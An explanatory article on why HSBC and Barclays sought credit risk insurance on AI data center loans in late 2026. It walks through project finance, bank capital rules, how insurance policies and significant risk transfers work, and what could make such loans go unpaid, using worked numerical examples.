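# Why HSBC and Barclays sought credit insurance on AI data center loans in October 2026

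## What did HSBC and Barclays set out to do in October 2026?

In October 2026, the London-based banks Barclays and HSBC were asking insurers to share the losses if borrowers failed to repay loans for AI data centers. Both banks were gauging insurers' interest in taking on some of the risk. Bloomberg News reported the two sets of talks at the end of the month but did not describe a signed policy at either bank.

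A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. AI needs very large ones. Much of the demand comes from hyperscalers, the cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta that build or rent data centers on a huge scale. The consultancy McKinsey projects that the world will spend $6.7 trillion on data centers by 2030. *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026) cites this figure to explain why borrowing will pay for a growing part of the construction. Banks supply some of the loans.

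The two banks were asking about credit risk insurance, in which an insurer charges a premium and pays an agreed share of the bank's loss on a named loan. European banks have bought this insurance for years, but the kind of loan was new in October, as was the amount at Barclays.

### Barclays: cover on more than $10 billion of debt

On 29 October Duarte and Shaw reported that Barclays was looking for protection against default on more than $10 billion of debt that finances AI infrastructure. Their information came from people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because the discussions were private. According to these people, Barclays had been sounding out insurers for some weeks, the talks were exploratory, and the bank had not yet decided on the size or timing of any deal. One of them added a detail about the terms, which Claims Journal (2026) also carried when it reprinted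 the story the next day: on some of the AI-linked facilities, Barclays wanted insurers to cover more than 50% of the credit risk. (A facility is a loan agreement that lets the borrower draw money up to a set amount.)

The risk Barclays wanted to shed could have been less than $5 billion, because the 50% applies only to some of the facilities and nobody has reported the share for the rest. If Barclays insured 60% of $4 billion of loans and 20% of another $6 billion, insurers would bear $3.6 billion of the risk. If it insured 60% of the whole $10 billion, they would bear $6 billion. Both cases fit the reported facts. The $10 billion is also only the debt on which Barclays wanted cover, and it may have lent or promised more to data centers.

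Barclays declined to comment, so everything known about its talks comes from unnamed people, except the motive. Duarte and Shaw write, without attributing the claim to anyone, that Barclays was acting to create capacity for more lending as hyperscalers' need for funds soared. Their sources may have told them this, or they may have inferred it from the way banks commonly use such insurance.

A week earlier, on 22 October, Barclays had announced that its third-quarter profit rose 12% to £2.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). Barclays was therefore probably not seeking insurance because it had already suffered large losses, though group-wide profit is very weak evidence of the condition of its data center loans.

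### HSBC: a mixed set of project loans

HSBC's inquiry was less specific than Barclays' and may have been much smaller. *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* (Duarte and Baigorri, 2026) reported preliminary discussions between the bank and insurers about a series of project finance deals, only some of which involved AI infrastructure. Project finance is lending to a company created for one project, repaid mainly from that project's income. The article's sources, also unnamed, warned that the talks might not lead to a deal. Beinsure's *HSBC Holdings seeks credit risk insurance for AI data center loans* (2026) noted that the size, the price and the insurers' names were undisclosed, so there is no HSBC figure to compare with Barclays' $10 billion.

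The same people said HSBC had earlier assessed insurers' interest in covering a portfolio of only data center loans. By late October it was discussing a broader set of loans. Nobody has explained the change. Insurers may have been more willing to cover data centers alongside other projects than on their own, since some had said they were close to their limits for the sector. Or HSBC may simply have had other project loans it wanted to insure.

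Unlike Barclays, HSBC responded to Duarte and Baigorri. A representative said that the plans were part of the bank's normal portfolio management and that its exposure to data centers was small. Chief Financial Officer Pam Kaur had made a similar point on the third-quarter results call on 27 October, before the report on the insurance talks came out (HSBC, 2026). Kaur said that HSBC was "not a big player at all in the US in data center lending", that the same was true in Asia, and that the business was "not a significant part of our growth story".

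These are the only on-the-record statements either bank has made about the matter. Kaur's quoted words cover the United States and Asia but not Europe or the Middle East, and they include no amount. The closest figure comes from a separate plan, in which HSBC was working on a significant risk transfer (a deal in which investors or insurers bear a defined slice of the losses on a loan portfolio that stays with the bank) for more than $1 billion of data center-linked loans. HSBC had total assets of $3,445 billion at the end of September, so a $1 billion portfolio would be about 0.03% of them. "Small" is a fair description if that portfolio is close to all of HSBC's data center lending, but it may be only a part.

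A bank can call its exposure small and still have reason to look for two ways to hedge it. The loans can be tiny next to the bank's total assets but large next to the amount it has decided to lend to one industry. A bank that expects to lend more may also want to try out the hedges early. "Normal portfolio management" would cover both explanations and several others, so it is weak evidence of motive.

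HSBC's interest in hedging these loans predates October. In September, the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞) relayed Bloomberg's account of the planned risk transfer, and HSBC declined to comment. Deutsche Bank had also considered a risk transfer on €2 billion of project finance loans, according to Beinsure.

Little had changed two weeks after the first reports. On 12 November, Duarte and Johnson (2026) wrote in *Marsh Says Fed Should Ease Up on Banks That Insure AI Loans* that Barclays "has been looking" for insurance on data center loans, again putting the amount above $10 billion, and that HSBC "has explored" a similar deal. They did not mention a completed deal or say that either bank had enlarged or dropped its plan.

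### How a bank lends to a data center

This example follows one small loan from the start to show why a bank might pay an insurer to share the risk. The numbers are invented, and real data center loans are often hundreds of times larger and shared by several banks.

A developer wants to build a data center that costs $15 million. It puts $5 million into a new company whose only business is this building. A bank lends the company the other $10 million. The company signs a lease with a cloud business, builds the data center, and uses the rent to pay interest and repay the loan over ten years.

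This is project finance, so repayment depends on one building and its tenants. If the tenant stops paying and the company runs out of money, the bank can usually take control of the building, the equipment and the contracts. It usually cannot claim the developer's other property unless the developer has given a guarantee.

The risk that a borrower does not repay a loan in full and on time is credit risk. Banks describe it with two estimates. The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within a year. The loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that is lost if that happens. With a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, the bank's expected loss on the $10 million loan is

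$10 million × 1% × 40% = $40,000 a year.

The bank can set the interest rate to cover an average loss of $40,000 a year. In this example, though, a single loan loses nothing in a typical year and $4 million in a bad one. A bank with thousands of unrelated loans can rely on the average, because interest from the other loans covers the few that default each year. That works less well when many loans depend on the same industry and could default together.

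When the $4 million loss comes, it falls first on the bank's shareholders, because most of the money a bank lends comes from depositors and from investors who have lent to the bank. The bank must repay them whether or not the data center finds a tenant.

### What the loan costs in capital

To make sure the shareholders' part is large enough, regulators require each bank to have a minimum amount of regulatory capital, meaning shareholders' money and similar funds that can absorb losses. The bank lends this money out, as it does deposits, but has no duty to pay it back.

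How much capital a bank needs depends on what it has lent and to whom. The rules give each loan a risk weight, a percentage that reflects its risk, and multiply the loan by it. The results add up to the bank's risk-weighted assets. Regulators then compare the two amounts:

capital ratio = regulatory capital ÷ risk-weighted assets.

The version of this ratio that banks and investors watch most closely counts only common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, the highest-quality kind, which is mainly shareholders' funds. HSBC's *Interim Results 2026* (2026) put its CET1 ratio at 14.1%, down 0.8 percentage points from the end of 2025. Barclays' *Q3 2026 Pillar 3 Report* (2026) gave a ratio of 12.4% at the end of September for Barclays Bank PLC, a legal entity within the Barclays group. The two figures are not directly comparable because HSBC's covers the whole group, while the Barclays figure covers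 only part of its group.

A small bank with $14.1 million of CET1 capital and $100 million of risk-weighted assets would have a ratio of 14.1%, the same as HSBC's. If it made the $10 million loan at a risk weight of 100%, its risk-weighted assets would rise to $110 million and its ratio would fall to 12.8%. To get back to 14.1%, it would need to add $1.41 million of capital or remove $10 million of other risk-weighted assets. At a risk weight of 50%, the loan would add $5 million to risk-weighted assets, and the bank would need only half as much extra capital.

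Shareholders expect a return on that $1.41 million. HSBC earned an annualized 18.2% on its shareholders' tangible equity in the first half of 2026. To earn the same rate on the capital behind this loan, our small bank would need the loan to bring in about $257,000 a year after costs and tax, more than six times the expected loss. So a lender can care a great deal about the capital a loan ties up even when it thinks default is unlikely.

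### Three possible motives

The published accounts of the October talks point to three ways an insurance policy on the loan could help the bank.

One purpose of credit insurance is to free regulatory capital. If the rules allow a lower risk weight on the insured part of a loan, the bank's risk-weighted assets fall and it needs less capital for that loan. Duarte and Baigorri, and Duarte and Shaw, describe this as a general effect of credit risk insurance, but they do not report that HSBC or Barclays gave it as a reason.

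Another reason to buy the insurance is to stay within a concentration limit, which is a cap, set by rules or by the bank itself, on lending to one borrower, connected group or industry. If the small bank had decided to risk no more than $30 million on data centers, three loans like this one would use up the whole amount, however much capital it had. Beinsure writes that banks face pressure to manage concentrated lending, but does not link this to a particular lender. The United States provides better evidence, because banks there buy this insurance even though it does not reduce their capital requirements. "Even if they don't get capital relief, they still see value", Azi Larsen of the insurance broker Marsh told Duarte and Johnson, who report that US lenders increasingly use it to cap their exposure to certain borrowers or industries. Marsh arranges such policies and so has an interest in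 saying that banks value them, but the American purchases are still evidence that capital relief is not the only reason banks want the insurance.

The third motive is to make room for more AI loans, which Duarte and Shaw say is Barclays' aim. It overlaps with the other two, since a bank that is short of capital or close to a limit cannot lend more until it fixes that problem. But a bank that frees capital can instead lend to homebuyers, pay a dividend, or keep a larger cushion against losses.

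Each motive should produce different evidence. A bank that wants capital relief needs a policy that regulators will recognize, at a premium lower than the value of the capital it frees. A bank that is close to its limits would first insure loans to its largest borrowers or to the sector where its lending is most concentrated, and it might accept insurance that brings no capital relief. A bank that wants to do more AI lending should make new data center loans after it buys the insurance.

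## How does credit insurance on a bank loan work?

The terms that Barclays and HSBC discussed with insurers are not public, so this example uses an invented policy with typical terms. A bank has lent $500 million to a company that owns one data center, and the company must repay $50 million at the end of each year for ten years. The bank wants insurers to bear half of the risk.

### Buying the policy

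The bank hires a broker, such as Marsh or Willis, to find insurers. The broker tells them what the data center costs, who rents it and for how long, and what the lenders could seize after a default. English law requires the buyer of insurance to make a "fair presentation" of the risk, which means telling insurers the important facts that it knows or ought to know. A bank that kept quiet about a tenant's plan to leave could lose some or all of its claim.

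Few insurers want $250 million of risk on a single borrower, so here four of them share it, taking $100 million, $75 million, $50 million and $25 million. Each owes only its own share, so if one insurer fails, the other three do not cover its part. The bank keeps the remaining $250 million of risk. Insurers usually require the lender to keep a substantial part, because a fully insured bank has little reason to choose borrowers carefully or to pursue them when they stop paying.

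The bank pays an annual premium of 1% of the insured amount. This is $2.5 million in the first year and falls as the borrower repays the loan. If the borrower never misses a payment, the bank pays $13.75 million in premiums over ten years and receives nothing from the insurers.

Suppose the loan has a PD of 1% and an LGD of 40%, like the smaller loan in the previous section. The expected loss on the insured half is then $1 million in the first year, and the premium is two and a half times that. Insurers normally charge more than the expected loss because they have to cover their costs, make a profit and survive bad years. The bank therefore needs a reason to buy insurance other than covering its average loss, such as freeing capital or protecting itself against a single large loss it could not comfortably bear.

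### From a missed payment to the final loss

The borrower repays $150 million over the first three years. At the end of the fourth it misses its $50 million installment, when it still owes $350 million. By then the bank has paid $8.5 million in premiums. (The example leaves out interest, which many policies also cover.)

The bank notifies the insurers, and a waiting period begins, which lasts 180 days in this policy. The borrower may find the money in that time, or the lenders may agree on a new repayment schedule. Meanwhile, the bank must keep trying to collect.

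If the borrower has still not paid when the 180 days end, the bank sends the insurers a proof of loss, which contains the loan agreement and evidence that the payment was due, that it did not arrive, and that the bank kept to the terms of the policy. The bank does not have to sue the borrower or sell the building first. The insurers pay half of the missed installment, $25 million, with the largest contributing $10 million and the smallest $2.5 million.

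That leaves $300 million of the loan. After a default, lenders can usually demand the whole balance at once, which bankers call acceleration. But the insurers may have promised to pay only on the original dates, in which case they can either pay the bank $25 million a year for another six years or settle early. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reports in *Basel III Reforms to Credit Insurance in the UK and EU* (2025) that it has advised clients on this mismatch. In this example, the insurers settle early and pay another $150 million, for a total of $175 million.

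A year later the bank sells the data center and has $210 million left after costs. It passes half of this, $105 million, to the insurers, who end up losing $70 million. The bank also loses $70 million, plus the $8.5 million it paid in premiums. Without insurance it would have lost $140 million.

The bank's loss depends heavily on how the policy divides recoveries. If the policy had given the insurers first claim on the sale money, they would have taken back their full $175 million and left the bank with $35 million. The bank would then have lost $140 million, the same as without insurance, and the policy would only have provided cash sooner. Banks therefore want recoveries split in the same proportions as the losses.

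### Who knows about the policy, and who controls the loan

The bank usually does not tell the borrower about the insurance, and many policies forbid the bank from doing so. A borrower who knew that insurers would pay half of a missed installment might expect an easier negotiation. The borrower still owes the same amount to the same bank on the same dates.

The bank remains the lender even after a default. It collects whatever the borrower pays, keeps its rights over the building and votes with any other lenders on what to do next. But it typically needs the insurers' consent to extend the loan or release collateral, and it must pursue the borrower as diligently as an uninsured lender would. Through subrogation, insurers that have paid a claim can also take over the bank's right to recover the money, up to their share.

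A bank and its insurers have even less control when several banks share a loan. If the $500 million were one bank's part of a $2 billion loan, that bank would have a quarter of the votes. The other lenders could choose a slow restructuring even if the bank and its insurers preferred a quick sale.

Simmons & Simmons reports that in recent years more insurers have written risk participation agreements and other guarantees instead of insurance policies. Under a guarantee, the firm notes, the bank owes no duty of fair presentation beforehand, and the insurer gains no right of subrogation when it pays. Courts look at a contract's substance, rather than its label, to decide whether it is insurance or a guarantee.

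### The wording that makes a policy count

A bank that wants capital relief has to satisfy its regulator as well as its insurers. The Bank of England's *Appendix to PS1/26* (2026), a summary of the UK rules that apply from January 2027, distinguishes funded credit protection, which is collateral the bank can keep or sell if the borrower defaults, from unfunded protection, which is a third party's promise to pay. Credit insurance is unfunded, and the rules treat it as a type of guarantee.

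The Capital Requirements Regulation, an EU law that the UK kept after Brexit, sets the main conditions for such a promise. The promise must be direct, meaning that the insurers owe the money to the bank itself. A policy that the developer bought for its own benefit would not qualify. The extent of the cover must also be clear and beyond dispute, so a policy could promise to pay "half of each missed payment of principal" but not "a fair share of the bank's losses".

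Insurers must not be able to cancel the cover on their own initiative or raise its price because the borrower has weakened. Otherwise they could collect premiums while the loan looked safe and cancel when the data center's tenant got into trouble. They may still cancel if the bank stops paying the premium, because the bank controls whether it pays.

The regulation also rules out clauses that could stop the insurers from paying in a timely manner. It does not define "timely" in days for a loan like this one, so lawyers argue over how long a waiting period can be. A longer wait gives the borrower more time to recover and may lower the premium, but it weakens the case that the policy pays promptly.

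Exclusions cause similar arguments. A bank can easily accept an exclusion for its own fraud because it controls its own conduct. A cyber exclusion is harder to accept because, if hackers shut down the data center and the tenant stopped paying rent, the insurers could refuse the claim even though the bank had done nothing wrong. Simmons & Simmons says it has advised on cyber exclusions and that the market has debated acceptable terms for ten years or more.

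Another of those questions is how the policy's due date fits with a default under the loan. A borrower can default without missing a payment, for example by taking on more debt than the loan agreement allows. The bank may then have the right to demand repayment, but it can't yet claim on the insurance if the policy covers only payments missed on their scheduled dates.

A policy that fails the regulatory conditions can still pay claims, but the bank cannot use it to reduce its capital requirement. Even a policy that meets them provides less capital relief under Basel 3.1 than many banks could previously get. Looser wording may be enough for a bank concerned only with how much it has lent to one industry.

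### How insurance compares with the alternatives

Claims Journal lists three other ways banks hedge loans: SRTs, derivatives and outright sales. The derivative that most resembles insurance is a credit default swap, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a named company defaults. The table compares the usual forms, with SRT figures from HedgeCo's *Santander and Goldman Sachs Are Preparing New Significant Risk Transfer Deals* (2026).

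| | Credit insurance | SRT | Credit default swap | Loan sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | An agreed share of the loss on a named loan | Usually the first 5–15% of a portfolio | The fall in value of a named company's debt after a default | All later losses on the part sold |
| Cash deposited | None | Usually the full amount at risk | Some collateral, which changes with market prices | The buyer pays the price of the loan |
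| Who bears the risk | Insurers | Funds and other investors, sometimes insurers | The seller of the swap | The buyer of the loan |
| Cost to the bank | A premium | Payments to investors, who can earn more than 10% a year on their slice | A fee set by the market | Future interest, plus any discount on the price |
| Does the bank keep the client? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in part, and not as a lender if it sells everything |

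A swap is a poor fit for most data center project loans. Swaps trade mainly on governments and large companies, so a bank is unlikely to find one on a company that owns a single building. It could buy a swap on the tenant instead. If Meta had signed the lease, for example, a swap on Meta would pay if Meta defaulted, but not if the developer ran out of money during construction. Swaps can also become expensive when banks most want them. Claims Journal reported that a measure of Meta's credit risk reached a record high in late October, as its spending plans renewed fears that it would borrow more. Banks must also record changes in a swap's market value in their accounts, even when the borrower is paying on time. They generally do not have to do this with insurance.

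Selling the loan removes more risk than the other methods because the bank no longer bears losses on the part sold. But the bank gives up the interest on that part, and many loan agreements require the borrower's consent to a sale. A developer who chose a bank as a long-term lender may not want it to sell after a few months, and the bank may want to make that developer's next loan.

Late October was also a bad time to sell loans. Duarte and Baigorri wrote that yields on bonds and loans tied to the AI buildout were soaring. When buyers can get a higher yield on new loans, they pay less for old ones. Pablo Salame, co-chief investment officer of the investment firm Citadel, said the credit market was "getting jammed" because it had not found a good way to offload the risks of this borrowing. A bank that could not sell its loans at a decent price had more reason to insure them.

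### HSBC's risk transfer on data center loans

The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reported that HSBC's talks with investors about a significant risk transfer (SRT) on its data center loans were preliminary in September, and that the terms, including the size of more than $1 billion, could still change. No completed deal has been reported.

Investors in an SRT typically deposit cash or other liquid assets at the start and receive regular payments. If borrowers default, the bank draws on the deposit, and investors get back only what is left at the end.

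Investors usually protect 5% to 15% of a portfolio, which would be $50 million to $150 million on $1 billion of loans. Suppose HSBC chose 10%. The first $100 million of losses would fall on investors and everything beyond that on HSBC. Insurance that covered half of every loan would behave quite differently. If the loans lost $L$ million in total, the two hedges would pay

insurance: $0.5 \times L$

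SRT: $L$, up to a maximum of 100.

If HSBC lost $40 million, insurers would pay it $20 million, whereas SRT investors would pay $40 million. If it lost $400 million, insurers would pay $200 million and SRT investors only $100 million. Both would pay the same amount on a loss of $200 million. In a portfolio of ten $100 million loans, each with an LGD of 40%, it would take five defaults to lose that much.

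So an SRT suits a bank that worries about a few defaults, while insurance on half of each loan is worth more if much of the industry fails at once. HSBC may have been interested in both because it wanted protection against both outcomes, or it may only have been comparing prices.

SRT investors charge a lot to take the first losses. In November the *Hong Kong Economic Journal* reported in *滙控擬藉兩宗SRT對沖546億企業貸款風險* that the Spanish bank BBVA was finalizing an SRT on about €4 billion of loans to medium-sized companies, paying investors about 7.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. At that rate, a $100 million slice would cost HSBC $7.25 million a year on top of the benchmark. This is only a rough guide, because lending to many medium-sized companies spreads risk more than lending to a few data centers.

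The same article gives some support to HSBC's description of its plans as normal portfolio management. HSBC was preparing two more SRTs, on roughly $3 billion of loans to large companies in the United States and $4 billion in the Asia-Pacific region. Together, these loans were up to seven times the size of the data center portfolio. Because HSBC also planned to hedge ordinary corporate loans on this scale, its plan to hedge data center loans doesn't necessarily mean it was unusually worried about them.

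### What Deutsche Bank was planning

Deutsche Bank is the other European lender named in reports of data center SRTs, but its plan is less clear. Beinsure mentions €2 billion of project finance loans, which could include power plants, roads and other projects, so the figure is not a reliable measure of Deutsche Bank's data center debt.

The German technology site heise relayed a Financial Times report that Deutsche Bank was considering an SRT to reduce its AI financing risk (*FT: Deutsche Bank seeks way out of AI financing risk*). The bank declined to comment. The report may concern an earlier stage of the plan that Beinsure mentions, or a separate idea.

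Two other Deutsche Bank deals are easy to confuse with it. On 1 October, 吳 (2026), in *德意志銀行擬轉移20億美元基金貸款風險 強化資本管理*, described a planned SRT on about $2 billion of subscription lines, which are short-term loans to private equity and credit funds awaiting money from their own investors. These loans have no direct connection with data centers. In March, Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank Nears SRT Deal Agreed Before Middle East War* (2026) reported a deal on $6.4 billion of corporate loans, in which investors were expected to cover a little over $500 million, or about 8%.

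Deutsche Bank has been more open than HSBC or Barclays about why it uses these transactions. According to 吳, Chief Financial Officer Raja Akram told analysts in July that the bank would launch a new SRT platform in the second half of the year to create more capital capacity. Akram was speaking about SRTs in general, so that motive may not apply to the data center loans.

A portfolio of only data center loans would be hard to place with investors. heise points out that SRT buyers prefer varied portfolios, and that Deutsche Bank would have to mix in quite different loans or pay investors more. Even in a mixed portfolio, investors quoted by Octus, a credit news service, warned that a 30% share of data centers can matter when the first-loss slice is thin. In a $1 billion portfolio, 30% is $300 million. If those loans lost a third of their value, the loss would wipe out a $100 million first-loss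 slice, even if every other borrower paid in full.

Octus's sources also said that the typical buyer of a data center SRT already owns part of the projects behind the loans, and they doubted that such deals really transfer risk. The cash deposit removes much of that concern for the bank, because the bank can draw on the money even if the investor is losing heavily elsewhere. But if the projects failed, the investor would lose money on both its ownership stake and the SRT.

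### Why a bank might choose insurance anyway

SRTs are well established in Europe, where euro area banks rely on them for protection on about €630 billion of loans, according to Jakubowski's November article, *ECB warns of growing risks from €630bn synthetic credit transfer market* (2026). SRTs on data center loans are more recent. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley was holding preliminary talks about an SRT on loans to AI infrastructure businesses, and Fortune (2025) called such deals a nascent part of the market. By late November 2026, JPMorgan and Citigroup were also looking for investors to share the risk on AI loans, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026).

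*Barclays, SocGen lead European banks to new corporate SRT highs* (Buttle, 2026) placed Barclays among the leaders in SRTs on corporate loans. It was published on 13 October, about two weeks before the news of Barclays' insurance talks, so inexperience with SRTs does not explain why the bank approached insurers.

Barclays may have sought insurance rather than an SRT because of the nature of the loans. An SRT works best on a pool of many loans, whereas insurers can cover one very large loan on its own. An SRT pays the first losses in full, but one or two defaults on very large loans could use up the investors' slice and leave the bank with the rest. An insurer that agrees to pay half of the loss on one loan still owes that half if a different loan defaults. Barclays may also have wanted to keep SRT investors willing to take on risk from other portfolios. No direct evidence supports either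 explanation, and Barclays could still be planning an SRT on the same debt.

### Insurers also take part in SRTs

Insurers also protect SRT portfolios, so a bank can use both insurers and SRT investors on the same loans. In a common arrangement, a fund deposits cash to cover the first losses and insurers promise to cover the next slice. On a $1 billion portfolio, the fund might take the first $50 million of losses and the insurers the next $50 million. The insurers deposit nothing, so their protection is unfunded, like an ordinary credit insurance policy.

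The International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers (IACPM) surveys the insurers every year. Those that took part protected about €4.7 billion of SRT slices in 2025, up 74% from €2.7 billion in 2024. The number of individual protections rose from 78 to 96, and the number of bank portfolios involved rose from 53 to 69. The average protection therefore grew from about €35 million to €49 million.

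These totals cover many kinds of lending and don't show how much went to data centers. Barclays' request to insure half of $10 billion in loans comes to $5 billion, close to everything the surveyed insurers took on through SRTs in 2025. The comparison is imperfect because an SRT slice absorbs losses much sooner than a half share of a loan does, and because insurers also write many ordinary credit policies. Still, $5 billion is a very large amount of cover for one bank to seek on loans to one industry.

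## What could make a data center loan go unpaid?

As of early December 2026, no borrower appears to have missed a payment on a large AI data center project loan. But lenders can renegotiate these loans privately, so a restructuring might never be reported. Several projects have already run into trouble. Problems can start years before a data center opens, and a borrower that has always paid on time can still default on the last day of the loan.

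### How the rent repays the loan

The project company that borrows to build a data center repays its lender from the tenant's rent. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 200-megawatt site costs about $2.2 billion to build and another $0.4 billion to connect to the grid. Lenders often supply 70% to 80% of that money. The chips and other equipment cost about another $5.6 billion, and hyperscalers pay for much of this themselves.

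Suppose a project company borrows $2 billion of the $2.6 billion for the building and its power supply. The bank charges 6.5% interest and wants $50 million of the loan repaid each year for seven years, with the rest due at the end. In the first year the company owes $130 million of interest and $50 million of principal, or $180 million in all. The tenant pays $260 million in rent, and running the building costs the company $26 million. Lenders compare what is left with what is due:

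debt service cover = income after running costs ÷ payments due = $234 million ÷ $180 million = 1.30.

If cover falls below 1, the company has to use its savings or ask its owners for money. Loan agreements usually set a minimum somewhat above 1, so the lender can step in before the cash runs out. The table shows the first year under four invented scenarios.

| | Rent | Running costs | Income | Payments due | Cover |
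|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $260m | $26m | $234m | $180m | 1.30 |
| Rent 20% lower | $208m | $26m | $182m | $180m | 1.01 |
| Rent 30% lower | $182m | $26m | $156m | $180m | 0.87 |
| Opens six months late | $130m | $13m | $117m | $180m | 0.65 |

The delay does the most damage in that first year, leaving the company $63 million short unless the bank postpones payments. Project companies often keep a reserve equal to six months of payments, here $90 million, which would cover the delay, or the 30% drop in rent for more than three years. If the tenant left and nobody replaced it, the reserve would run out in just over five months.

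### Delays before the building opens

A developer first needs permission to build, and in 2026 that became much harder to get in the United States. On 23 October, days before the news about HSBC and Barclays, S&P Global Ratings warned that moratoriums and cancellations could weaken the credit of data center projects. It tracked 146 delayed or canceled US projects and linked about three quarters of them to local opposition (Insurance Journal, *Data Centers Face Downgrade Risk Amid Local Pushback, S&P Says*, 2026). Residents complained about energy costs, water use and noise, among other things. After the November midterm elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk (Wilden, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, 2026).

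These numbers are much larger than the number of loans in danger, because the banks lose nothing if a town blocks a project before the developer has borrowed. The risk is greater when the bank has already paid out money and a later permit fails, or a new ban stops the next phase of construction. S&P's concern was the lease, because a developer that misses its deadline may owe the tenant rent credits (periods of free or cheaper rent), and after a long enough delay the tenant may have the right to leave. In the example, three months of free rent would cost the company $65 million on top of what it lost by opening late.

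A site that has its permits may still wait years for electricity. Project Jupiter in New Mexico has had trouble with both permits and power. The software and cloud company Oracle committed to rent the site, which helped the developers borrow some $18 billion from about 20 banks in 2025. In the summer of 2026 the state land commissioner rejected part of the plans. In September Oracle sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a legal term for events outside a party's control that can excuse it from a contract. The reason was delays in securing power, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026).

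According to Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, Oracle reserved the right to pay its rent later and said the project was on schedule. It did not cancel the lease or miss a payment. Peck suggests that investors in hyperscalers' bonds might take some comfort from the episode, because it showed that these companies can push back on their commitments. But it is bad news for the banks that lent to the project, because the project company cannot use delayed rent to repay them.

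Construction can also cost more than planned. A 15% overrun on the $2.6 billion project would be $390 million, and the owners have put in only $600 million. The owners may well pay for the overrun, since they could lose their $600 million if they abandon the project. If they refuse, the lenders must either put in more money or try to sell an unfinished building. A chip shortage can also leave a finished data center with too few chips, so it may earn less than the lenders expected.

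Innis (2026), in *Data Center Tenants Take On More Risk In $3 Trillion Market*, reported in January that hyperscalers were taking on more construction risk as tenants than ever before. But a guarantee from a strong company may not start until the building is operating. The essay *The AI infrastructure financing loop* (2026) describes Google's promise to repay bondholders if its partner Fluidstack, a smaller AI cloud company, defaults on its leases. The promise takes effect only once the data centers are operating and the leases have begun, so it would not help bondholders whose building was never finished.

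### Tenants that cannot or will not pay

Once the building is open, repayment of the loan depends mostly on the tenant. The safest case is a long lease to a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating, because the rent comes from a company with large earnings outside AI. If Microsoft had signed a 15-year lease on the building in the example, it would owe the rent even if it no longer needed the space.

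Hyperscalers don't always sign such long leases. Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta will rent in Louisiana, has $27 billion of debt against roughly $30 billion of assets. Meta's lease starts in 2029 and can run for 20 years, but it comes up for renewal every four years, when Meta can give up some or all of the campus. To reassure lenders, Meta gave them a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, the owners put the property up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below an agreed minimum. For example, if the minimum were $20 billion and the property sold for $14 billion, Meta would pay $6 billion. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta itself, so it evidently considered the guarantee nearly as good as a direct promise from Meta to repay.

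Smaller AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, are much riskier tenants. They buy chips, often with borrowed money, and rent out the computing power. The best known is CoreWeave, which had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June. It sold bonds that month at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October investors wanted about 15% to hold them (EconoTimes, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*, 2026). That was roughly 10 percentage points more than the US government paid to borrow for ten years. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of company (Phillips and Peck, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, 2026). High yields make default more likely, though not certain, because they make it more expensive for CoreWeave to replace old debt.

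A neocloud's landlord also depends on the neocloud's customers. If one AI developer supplies most of the neocloud's income and cancels its contract, the neocloud may be unable to pay its rent. The lender's best hope might then be that the developer still needs the computing power and takes over the lease.

When an AI developer rents a data center directly rather than through a hyperscaler, the lender depends on a young company to pay the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not support large infrastructure loans on their own. They typically rented computing power through hyperscalers, whose credit in effect substituted for theirs. To judge the risk of Barclays' $10 billion of debt, outsiders would therefore need to know who rents the data centers behind it and who guarantees the rent.

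### Chips that lose value

Chips lose value much faster than buildings. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago, writes in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that faster AI chips displace older ones every two or three years and that nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. This matters most to lenders whose collateral is the chips. Hepp estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion against chips and other assets.

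In August, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion in this way for about five years. The customer contracts behind the loan last about three years on average (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). CoreWeave will probably have to renew those contracts or find new customers for aging chips before it can repay the loan.

Lenders sometimes get a guarantee against this risk too. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips sell for less than the debt, Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall. Hepp objects that the guarantee is weakest when lenders would need it, because if several AI developers stopped paying at once, used chips would flood the market while Broadcom's sales were falling.

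A bank that lends only against the building is less exposed to obsolete chips, because the tenant usually bears that loss. But new chips can make the building obsolete too. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of modern AI chips can draw 80 to 120 and often needs liquid cooling. If the next generation needs even more power or cooling, the owner may have to spend heavily on upgrades before a new tenant will move in. Published descriptions of Barclays' loans as financing "AI infrastructure" could cover both buildings and chips.

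### The balance due at the end

In the example, the company repays $350 million over seven years and still owes $1.65 billion when the loan matures. It can't pay that out of one year's rent, so it has to find a new lender or sell the building.

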